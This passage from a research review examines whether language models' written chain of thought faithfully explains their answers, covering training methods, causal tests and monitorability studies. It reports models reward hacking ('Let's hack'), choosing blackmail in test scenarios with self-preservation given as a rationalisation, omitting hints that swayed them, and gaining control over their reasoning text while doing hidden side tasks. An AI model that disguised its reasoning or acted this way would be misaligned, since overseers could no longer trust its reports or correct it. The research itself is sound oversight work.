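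A correct guess also earns the full reward. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that abandoned its attempt to solve a competition mathematics problem and gave a final answer that, according to its own output, its reasoning did not support.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by training a small, 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. They cut its reasoning short at successive points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from that answer's probability after the full reasoning. During RLVR this difference shrank on 19 of the 40 tasks, so on those tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning.

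They also trained a version of the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, the direct version did about as well as the one that wrote out its reasoning. On the other tasks, the reasoning version did 18 percentage points better. This fits the explanation that RLVR strengthens reasoning where it helps but not elsewhere, although larger models on harder tasks may behave differently.

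Developers often add a penalty for length, because long reasoning is expensive. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested a penalty that applies only when every response in a group is correct (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026). Responses up to the median length keep their full reward, and above the median the penalty rises steadily to 1 for the longest. If four correct responses have 100, 200, 300 and 500 tokens, the median is 250 and the rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, so the longest correct response earns no more than a wrong answer.

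After 200 training steps with this penalty, the open model GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on graduate-level science questions shrank from an average of about 71 sentences to 24. Another model rated the reasoning for completeness and clarity on a 0-to-4 scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Most of the deleted text was evidently unnecessary, but some of it had helped readers follow the solution.

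### Rewarding each step

A process reward scores every step instead of only the final answer. The scorer is usually a second network trained on examples of good and bad steps. For 17 × 24, it could give "17 × 20 = 340" a high score and "17 × 4 = 58" a low one in the same response. These scores show where the model went wrong, and they reduce the reward for a lucky guess after bad reasoning.

But a step can be valid even if the model didn't rely on it. If a model recalled a memorised answer and wrote out a multiplication to match, it would still get full marks, because every line is correct. Process rewards therefore make the text a better justification of the answer, without checking that it explains how the model reached it.

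Grading a model's reasoning could even make it a worse explanation. Suppose the prompt accidentally includes the answer key, and the model copies from it. "The key says 408, so I will answer 408" would be faithful, but a grader looking for valid arithmetic would prefer a long multiplication that played no part in the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, warns that directly shaping the reasoning may make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. The paper also says that doing so might make models reason more safely, and calls for more research on the trade-off.

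Some developers therefore avoid grading the reasoning, but it is easy to grade it by accident. OpenAI found that it had done so in some of its training, and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well people can monitor the models. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

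Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader only partly protects it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, rewards that fail to capture what developers want.

### Copying another model's reasoning

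Distillation trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student learns to predict the teacher's reasoning and answer token by token, just as in fine-tuning on human solutions. This gives a small model much of a large model's ability with little compute.

Training a student model on a teacher's written reasoning is also a weak basis for explanation. Even if the teacher's text describes how the teacher reached its answers, the student may reach the same answers in a different way. For example, a teacher might need to write out the steps of 340 + 68, while the student has seen the answer, 408, so often that it could give it immediately. The student would still write the steps because the training text contains them.

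Studies differ on how much this matters. Fu and colleagues found that RLVR made answers depend more on the written reasoning, while distilled models kept the weaknesses of ordinary language models. Yu and colleagues found that copying could help. On eight tasks where the small model's reasoning had almost no effect on its answers, they fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini before applying RLVR. By the end of RLVR, their measure of the reasoning's importance was about 0.4 with 64 examples and about 0.05 with none.

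The two results may be compatible. Yu and colleagues' model learned to imitate reasoning without the final answers and then went through RLVR, a stage that a model trained only by imitation lacks. Imitation may have taught it useful steps that it would rarely have written on its own, and the reward could then strengthen them.

### Why hard problems force reasoning into the text

So far, the training gives little reason to treat a chain of thought as an explanation. The best reason comes from the models' design, and Korbak and colleagues make it central to their case.

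Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A transformer with 50 layers can therefore perform at most about 50 consecutive operations before it has to write something. If a problem needs thousands of operations, each depending on the last, the intermediate results must pass through the text.

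Someone given five cups in a row and a list of moves that rearrange them can find the final order by writing down the new order after each move. Counting how often each move occurs is not enough, because the order of the moves matters. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical version of this problem with 60 possible arrangements. They treat a transformer that runs a fixed number of times as a "shallow" circuit, meaning one whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. According to an earlier result in complexity theory, no shallow circuit can do better on long enough lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

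He and colleagues prove that replacing a transformer's reasoning with filler text brings it back under this limit, however it was trained. As predicted, their small four-layer models solved lists of 8 to 128 moves with written steps but did no better than chance without them. The limit for ordinary mathematics is unknown, but on two sets of competition problems, erasing the reasoning of open models lowered their accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

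On a problem like this, the model has no memorised answer like the 408 and no way to get the answer before it reasons, so its reasoning cannot be a story made up to fit one. He and colleagues also prove that no shallow computation could produce a successful model's reasoning, even approximately.

The proof doesn't require the text to be readable. A model could record the order of the cups as a list of colours or nonsense words, if it could decode them later. Korbak and colleagues answer that pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their usual senses. Experience so far supports this. Models that cheat in training have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and answers.

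More seriously, the argument covers only problems that need long reasoning. The lender's rule in the loan example adds two numbers and compares the total with 80, which a transformer can easily do without writing anything. The same may be true of many judgements that people want explained, such as whether a job applicant seems suitable. A model may still write out its real reasons, a tendency Korbak and colleagues find useful, but it doesn't have to. Even on a hard problem, the model needs to write out only the long calculation, and the text can omit a quick judgement that decided which calculation to do.

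### How long the argument will hold

The boundary between easy and hard problems also moves as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how difficult competition mathematics problems can be before a model answering without written reasoning fails half the time. It measured difficulty by problem length in minutes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

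Model design may also change. The trade news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running some layers repeatedly before writing a token. If so, Astra can do more consecutive steps without writing them down than its number of layers suggests. The theorem by He and colleagues would still apply if the number of repetitions were fixed, but only to longer problems.

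A second argument for trusting the reasoning text was that models had little control over it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, published in March 2026 by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

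That argument weakened within months. OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, on the question-answering part of the test.

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except a question about a US official's nickname. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly. That text is clearly not an explanation of the answer, but a model with this much control could presumably write an irrelevant passage that looks more like one.

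However, the question about the nickname needed only recall. OpenAI also gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only with at least 1,000 tokens of output, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did always detected this. The model's need to write out its reasoning therefore remains a reason to trust the text, even though its lack of control over the text no longer is. This need supports reading a chain of thought as at least part of the explanation on problems well beyond what the model can do silently, but much less so on easier ones.

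### How this compares with the causal proposals

RLVR has some features in common with the causal proposals. It relies on outcomes that a program can check, which Scientist AI also treats as its best source of facts. It also samples intermediate steps that nobody specified in advance. If x is the question and z is a chain of thought, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(correct | x, z),

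where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. When a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this is also the average reward. Each term is the product that guides the sampling method behind Scientist AI's Explainer, so both approaches favour steps that make a known answer likely.

But RLVR only trains a model to increase the total. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering correctly whatever reasoning it writes. Another writes good reasoning 90% of the time and is then always right, and writes bad reasoning 10% of the time and is then always wrong. Both earn an average reward of 0.9. Only an intervention, such as replacing good reasoning with bad, can distinguish them. The first model would still be right 90% of the time, and the second would always be wrong.

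Ordinary RLVR never makes that replacement. Its samples contain some of the same information, since each group shows how often different chains lead to correct answers, but the reward is no higher when the model's answer depends on what it wrote. Researchers can add a test of this kind to the reward, or check whether the text correctly predicts the model's answers to altered questions, but the standard method includes neither.

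The other difference is that a chain of thought does not have to state a causal model. For the refused loan applicant, a model might write, "Income of 40 plus savings of 30 is 70, which is below 80." A reader can work out that savings of 40 would have been enough, and test this by changing the application. The model might instead write, "The applicant's finances look weak", which gives no definite prediction about any other case. If the correct answer is to refuse, both responses receive the same reward. The reward also does not require the model to apply the same rule to the next applicant, so even the more precise sentence may describe a rule that the model does not follow.

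## Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but that order does not show that the model used the reasoning. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which ordinary RLVR does not do. Several groups have done this, and their results conflict, most of all on whether RLVR makes answers depend more on the reasoning.

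### Four causal structures

Fu and colleagues use a structural causal model (SCM) of a model's written text to distinguish four structures, which differ in what affects the answer. They count the exploratory thinking and the written steps together as the reasoning.

| Structure | Reasoning affects the answer | Instruction affects the answer directly | What the model is probably doing |
|---|---|---|---|
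| Chain | Yes | No | Working the answer out |
| Common cause | No | Yes | Explaining an answer it already has |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | Recalling a memorised answer |

A question affects the answer directly when its effect bypasses the written reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, writes 340 + 68, and answers 408. In a chain, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, so changing the 68 to 58 should change the answer to 398. With a common cause, the question produces both the reasoning and the answer directly, so the answer should stay at 408 after the same change.

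### Testing each link

Fu and colleagues test the written steps by replacing them with random reasoning while keeping the instruction and the thinking the same. They test the thinking in the same way. To test the instruction, they keep the reasoning and add a wrong suggestion to the question, in the form "I think the answer is w". They measure each effect as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost, and count a link as present if the loss is statistically significant. Isolation therefore means that this kind of suggestion has no effect on the answer, but the question may still affect it in other ways.

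On three-digit multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99% of the time. With random steps, its accuracy fell to 65.2%. Random thinking left it at 98.8% and a wrong suggestion at 98.2%, and neither change was significant, so the causal structure is a chain. GPT-4's results show that the structure can depend on the task. Random steps reduced its accuracy on multiplication from 81.6% to 4%, but on nine-digit addition only from 99.8% to 99.4%, so it apparently needed its written steps to multiply but not to add. A wrong suggestion did reduce its accuracy on addition, to 82.6%.

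The full study covered five ordinary language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, and five reasoning models. Each did six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic, with between 204 and 600 questions per task. Chains made up 30% of the results for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. Replacing the reasoning made no significant difference in 47% of the results for ordinary models and about 6% for reasoning models. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason almost entirely through RLVR, had chains on five tasks, as did DeepSeek-R1, whose training combined RLVR with distillation. The three distilled models had chains on three tasks each.

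These labels can overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, replacing DeepSeek-R1's steps with random ones reduced its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74%. This still counts as a chain because the drop is significant.

One reason may be that the exploratory thinking was still there and already contained the answer. The researchers changed only one variable at a time, which can miss causes, as in the rain and sprinkler example. The lack of an effect from random thinking also doesn't show that the thinking was useless, since it may have produced the steps that the test held fixed.

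The labels also depend on the number of questions in the test. For one small model, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 3.8% on a logic test with 204 questions and by 3.1% on another with 600. Only the 3.1% drop was statistically significant, so the first result is labeled a chain and the second a full connection. The effect sizes are therefore more informative than the number of chains.

### What training does to the links

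Fu and colleagues compared training methods by testing related models before and after each stage. The table gives averages over six tasks. Preference training here is direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour responses that people prefer.

| Model | Accuracy lost with random steps | Accuracy lost with a wrong suggestion | Chains, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 39.9% | 36.9% | 3 |
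| The same after instruction tuning | 32.4% | 39.4% | 0 |
| The same after preference training | 30.1% | 19.7% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained only | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0 |
| The same after RLVR | 64.9% | 15.4% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| The same after RLVR | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |

They conclude that RLVR strengthens the causal chain, while instruction tuning, training on human preferences and distillation weaken it. The figures support the claim about RLVR better than the claim about the other methods. When RLVR started from the pretrained Qwen model, answers came to depend much more on the steps, mostly because of large changes on the two arithmetic tasks. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, the number of causal chains rose from one to four, but the average effect of the steps fell slightly. The new chains appeared because wrong suggestions no longer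 had a significant effect on three of the tasks. On addition, the loss caused by the wrong suggestion rose from 7.2% before RLVR to 20.4% after it.

The evidence against instruction tuning comes from the Mistral models, but the two Qwen starting points suggest the opposite. The instruction-tuned Qwen model relied more on its steps and much less on the suggestion. For distillation, the closest comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same pretrained network. The distilled model was more accurate, but both had three chains, and the strengths of their links barely differed. This is evidence that distillation adds nothing to the causal structure, not that it weakens it.

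A separate test did show a weakness of distillation. The researchers added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that uses neither letter. On the original problems, a small model distilled on one set of solutions beat a model trained with RLVR on the same data, but it did worse on the altered ones. During RLVR, the share of accuracy that the instruction-tuned Qwen model lost to such distractions fell from 39% to about 17%. This is consistent with the idea that RLVR mainly teaches models to ignore irrelevant information.

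### Planting an error

Random reasoning is easy to recognise as nonsense. Han, Lee and Do (2026) instead used OpenAI's o3 to write plausible reasoning with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. They placed it at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue. Their benchmark, *RFEval*, has 7,186 such cases in seven areas, including code, mathematics, legal decisions and paper reviews.

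A model counts as faithful on a case if it meets two conditions. Its response must be consistent both with and without the planted text, so whenever it changes position, it must explain what was wrong before. The planted text must also change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer from the first run. Three continuations illustrate these conditions for a model that normally answers 408 and is given planted text containing the error 17 × 4 = 58.

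| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 58 and answers 398 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Points out that 17 × 4 is 68 and answers 408 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| Concludes 398 in its reasoning, then answers 408 without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |

The last response is a bad explanation by any standard, because the answer contradicts the reasoning. The second seems to be a good one, but it fails under the definition of influence because it returns to the original answer. A model that is good at finding mistakes can therefore get a low score.

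Across twelve open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted error and fewer from lack of influence, so penalties for open corrections explain only part of the total. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73.3% faithful, and Magistral-Small did worst, with 26.1%. Size did not reliably predict faithfulness, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored lower than gpt-oss-20b. Models were faithful on 70% of legal cases but only 28% of mathematics cases and 24% of coding cases. Mathematics has one right answer to return to, whereas a legal argument can often go either way, so a model can follow the planted text without contradicting itself.

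*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports much higher failure rates from a similar test. A "critic" model reversed the logic of the first step in the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o, and the agent then generated the rest again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the old one. A case counted as a violation if the answers were nearly the same despite the contradictory step. Violation rates were 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

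In one case the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and its final answer had a similarity of 0.97 to the original. Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the reasoning is "theater", but also observes that the agent often detects the contradiction in a later step and drops the false premise. In those cases the answer may well depend on the later steps, and the test shows only that one false sentence was not enough to change the answer about a well-known fact. The precision of the rates is also unclear, because the paper describes its sample both as 500 queries and as 30 reasoning traces.

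### Measuring the effect step by step

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measure confidence. They corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", delete everything after it, and compare the model's preference for the correct answer with its preference after the full, correct reasoning. If M is the margin by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeds that of the best alternative, the effect is

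100 × (M with correct reasoning − M with corrupted reasoning) / |M with correct reasoning|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, which means the model gives the right answer a larger margin after bad reasoning than after good reasoning.

The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 problems per task. On school mathematics problems, the effect was about 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B, so all three relied heavily on the written steps. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek and −52 for Gemma. Gemma solved 99% of these puzzles, so it apparently didn't use its written logic to solve them.

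The study mainly claims that steps matter up to a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, and hardly at all afterwards. Its detailed results vary more than this suggests. The horizon is the step with the largest effect, and it ranges from step 5 of 8 on the mathematics problems to the last of 16 steps on the logic puzzles, where there are no later steps to show a decline. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the later steps also makes the results ambiguous. A small effect at step 10 could mean that the model does not use step 10, or that the first nine steps were already enough.

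They also scored only problems that the models had answered correctly. This is common practice, but Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that it can inflate the result. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct, and A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit. The difference between the score for correct answers and the score for all answers is exactly

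Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. Suppose a model gets 80 problems out of 100 right, and responds properly to edits on 60 of those 80 but on only 5 of the other 20. The score is 75% for correct answers and 65% for all of them. The covariance is 0.6 − 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.8 gives the gap of 10 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, Pan and Pan found a gap in this direction for all four models they tested, including one of 7.4 points for GLM-5.3. Part of the reason is that models do better on easy problems in both respects.

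### Why the studies disagree about RLVR

*Project Ariadne* and the study of faithfulness decay do not show what RLVR does, because neither tested a model trained with it. The other studies had mixed results. Fu and colleagues found more chains after RLVR. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short and found that answers depended less on it after RLVR on 19 of 40 tasks. Han and colleagues found that RLVR after fine-tuning on worked solutions reduced the share of faithful results from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B, and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. When MiMo went straight from pretraining to RLVR, the share hardly changed (59.3% before and 58.7% after).

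Much of the conflict arises because the tests measure different properties. Most of the improvement that Fu and colleagues found in their instruction-tuned model was resistance to a wrong suggestion, which the other two tests do not measure. A model scores well on *RFEval* if it follows a planted error or explains its disagreement on the way to a third answer. Training for correct answers encourages it to return to the right answer with or without an explanation. Han and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, having found that a publicly available reward for reasoning steps, applied to the distilled DeepSeek models, scored inconsistent responses slightly higher on average than consistent ones, 0.67 against 0.63.

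The effect of RLVR also varies by task. Yu and colleagues found that dependence on the reasoning rose reliably only where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Where the reasoning had little effect on the answer before training, it rarely had more afterwards. The pretrained Qwen model that Fu and colleagues tested was an exception on addition. With random steps, it lost about 5% of its accuracy before RLVR and 98% afterwards.

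RLVR probably has no single effect on faithfulness. It makes the answer depend more on the written steps where those steps greatly improve accuracy, and it makes some models harder to distract, but it provides little incentive for the text to be consistent with the answer. All the controlled comparisons used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the balance of these effects may differ in the largest reasoning models.

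### Edits that the model would not have written

All these experiments assume that a model responds to altered reasoning as it would to its own. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning to discourage these actions, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had effects close to zero on average.

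The researchers then let the model continue its own reasoning many times from the same point and selected continuations that expressed the same idea. These continuations had much larger effects than the foreign sentences, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the blackmail altogether. The foreign sentences often fitted badly, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. A test that inserts such sentences can therefore make reasoning appear to have no effect when the model's own reasoning has a large one. This is a serious problem for *Project Ariadne*, which reverses premises into statements that GPT-4o is unlikely to have produced itself.

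Removing a sentence may not remove the idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared, and then measured the effect of its absence. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The experiment suggests that self-preservation, which a reader of the reasoning would naturally take as the motive, was mostly a rationalisation.

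Editing the written reasoning can also exaggerate its effect on the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models lists of invented facts and questions that required looking up two to six of those facts in turn. They changed one written step to a different name and checked whether the final answer changed to the one that name implied. They then repeated the test without changing the text, by transplanting the activations at that step from a run in which the model had written the other name.

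For the 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, and transplanting activations did so in 76.9%. Transplants at random positions did so in only 11.3%, so most of the written steps contributed to the answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model used its steps less, and transplants changed its answer as predicted in 68% of cases with two lookups but 30% with six.

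Text edits may overstate how much the written reasoning causes the answer, because a model that rereads an altered transcript may go along with it even if it would normally have reached its answer another way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore suggest treating scores from text edits as upper bounds, which goes a little too far. The blackmail scenarios show that edits can also give results that are much too low. Transplanting has limits too. Transplanting the original fact in the prompt should always change the answer but did so only 83% of the time, which may explain part of the gap between edits and transplants.

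### Influences that the text leaves out

Even if the steps cause the answer, they may omit something that shaped them. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the prompt rather than editing the reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers, although the models' reasoning did not mention them (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Rewarding correct answers during training raised these rates modestly at first, but they then levelled off.

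Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models in 2026 and found a much wider range of acknowledgement rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them.

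Part of the variation comes from the measurement method. Three methods of deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses. The rate also varies with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what a missing hint implies, arguing that these tests measure only whether a model mentions a known hint. A text can omit the hint and still describe much of the reasoning accurately, so it may just be incomplete. A text that mentions the hint also passes even if the hint did not cause the answer.

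An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter model questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions, they selected responses that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model answered B, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

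In this experiment, the hint influences the answer through the written reasoning. If that were its only route, the structure would be a chain, which Fu and colleagues consider ideal. The explanation would still not mention the professor, without whom the model would probably have answered differently. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats the reasoning's influence on the answer and its faithfulness as separate properties, which may need separate training signals.

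The omission matters most when the unmentioned factor should not count. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using the same résumé under names typical of Black or white men and women. Sentences in its reasoning that called the candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely, so they were causes of the decision. But the name affected how often the model gave particular reasons, and these shifts helped explain the bias in its decisions. A rejected candidate could read an accurate account of the reasons for the decision and learn nothing about the part their name had played. Running the model many times with different names would reveal the name's effect.

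## Whether models can be trained to explain themselves by testing counterfactuals

If a model rejects a job candidate and gives lack of experience as the reason, an employer can change the name on the résumé and run the model again. If the decision changes, the explanation left something out. Developers can run many tests like this during training and reward explanations that match the results.

### Grading an explanation by its predictions

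Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the system's output on changed inputs. In the loan example, a test could take four steps:

1. A model refuses the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 30, and writes an explanation.
2. A tester changes the application, for example by raising savings to 40.
3. An observer, usually another language model, reads the original case and the explanation and predicts the new decision.
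4. The tester runs the model on the changed application and checks the prediction.

An explanation that states the lender's rule passes this test, while "the applicant's finances look weak" leaves the observer guessing.

Developers don't need to write down a structural causal model (SCM) for this test. Changing the application is an intervention on the system's input, and running the system shows the effect, so developers can produce as many graded examples as they have the compute to run. The grades only cover how the system's outputs depend on its inputs. They contain no information about how a pay rise affects savings or about the steps inside the network.

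The grades also don't measure whether the reasons are good ones. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses simulatability as a training objective, gives the hypothetical example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That policy would be foolish, but an auditor could use an accurate statement of it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

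An observer can often predict the new answer without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

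If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or one third, because they remove a third of the errors. A negative gain means the explanations misled the observer.

### How well models explain themselves without this training

By this measure, ordinary models' explanations are useful but unreliable. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real records, and the models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped observers predict every model's answers, with gains of between 11% and 37%.

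However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which causes some prediction errors even when its explanation is sound. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation instead of treating a single run as conclusive.

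A harder task is to name the change that would have flipped the decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models this task in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using cases with only two to four features. They ran each model on every possible combination of feature values to find the smallest change that would have flipped its decision.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that flipped the decision, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. To make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, the share of counterfactuals that flipped the decision fell from 97% to 36%. In the loan example, a model would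 first tell the applicant that an income of 500 would have been enough, and then, when asked for the minimum, give 41, which is too low.

The models apparently struggled to predict their own behaviour. o3 could compare distances between cases perfectly, and in the one model the researchers tested with reworded prompts, 91% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings. But 30 samples of reasoning by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model contained no attempt to work out what the model itself would have answered, and were written as if some other system had made the decision. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another context.

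*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for large models. Ten models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters were asked to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classification of them would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 study had found no clear relationship with general ability, but it tested only fairly large models and compared their answers with the true minimum change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, which is less demanding. Changing "terrible" to "great" will probably flip the classification of a review even if the model cannot locate its threshold precisely.

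They also found that prompting can make explanations less faithful. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits overlapped more with passages that people had marked as relevant but flipped the model's answer less often. The earlier *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. It proposed a demanding test for any training method, which is whether training on one kind of explanation improves other kinds.

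### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts designed Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) to reward a chain of thought for making the model predictable. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Create pairs of questions. In the simpler version, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the changed question omits it. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
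2. Run the model on both questions and keep its chain of thought for the original.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the original question, the chain of thought, the answer and the changed question. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to the changed question.
4. Repair the unfaithful texts. An untrained copy of the model rewrites each one, for example to admit the cue's influence, and has up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes the simulator's test.
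5. Train the model to make the faithful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

Apart from a small constant, the loss in the last step is

−R × [log p + 0.4 × log(1 − q)],

where p is the probability of the faithful text and its answer, and q is the probability of the unfaithful text and its answer. The weight R is 5 if reading the text changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

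Because p includes the answer, training on an honest admission also makes the cue-following answer more likely. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 could make the model follow cues more often, while a weight of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in large models. CST rewards the model for being open about deferring to professors, but does not try to stop it from doing so.

With planted cues, the simulator works as a monitor that tries to detect when a cue changed the answer. Recall is the share of influenced answers that it detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. Hase and Potts combine them as

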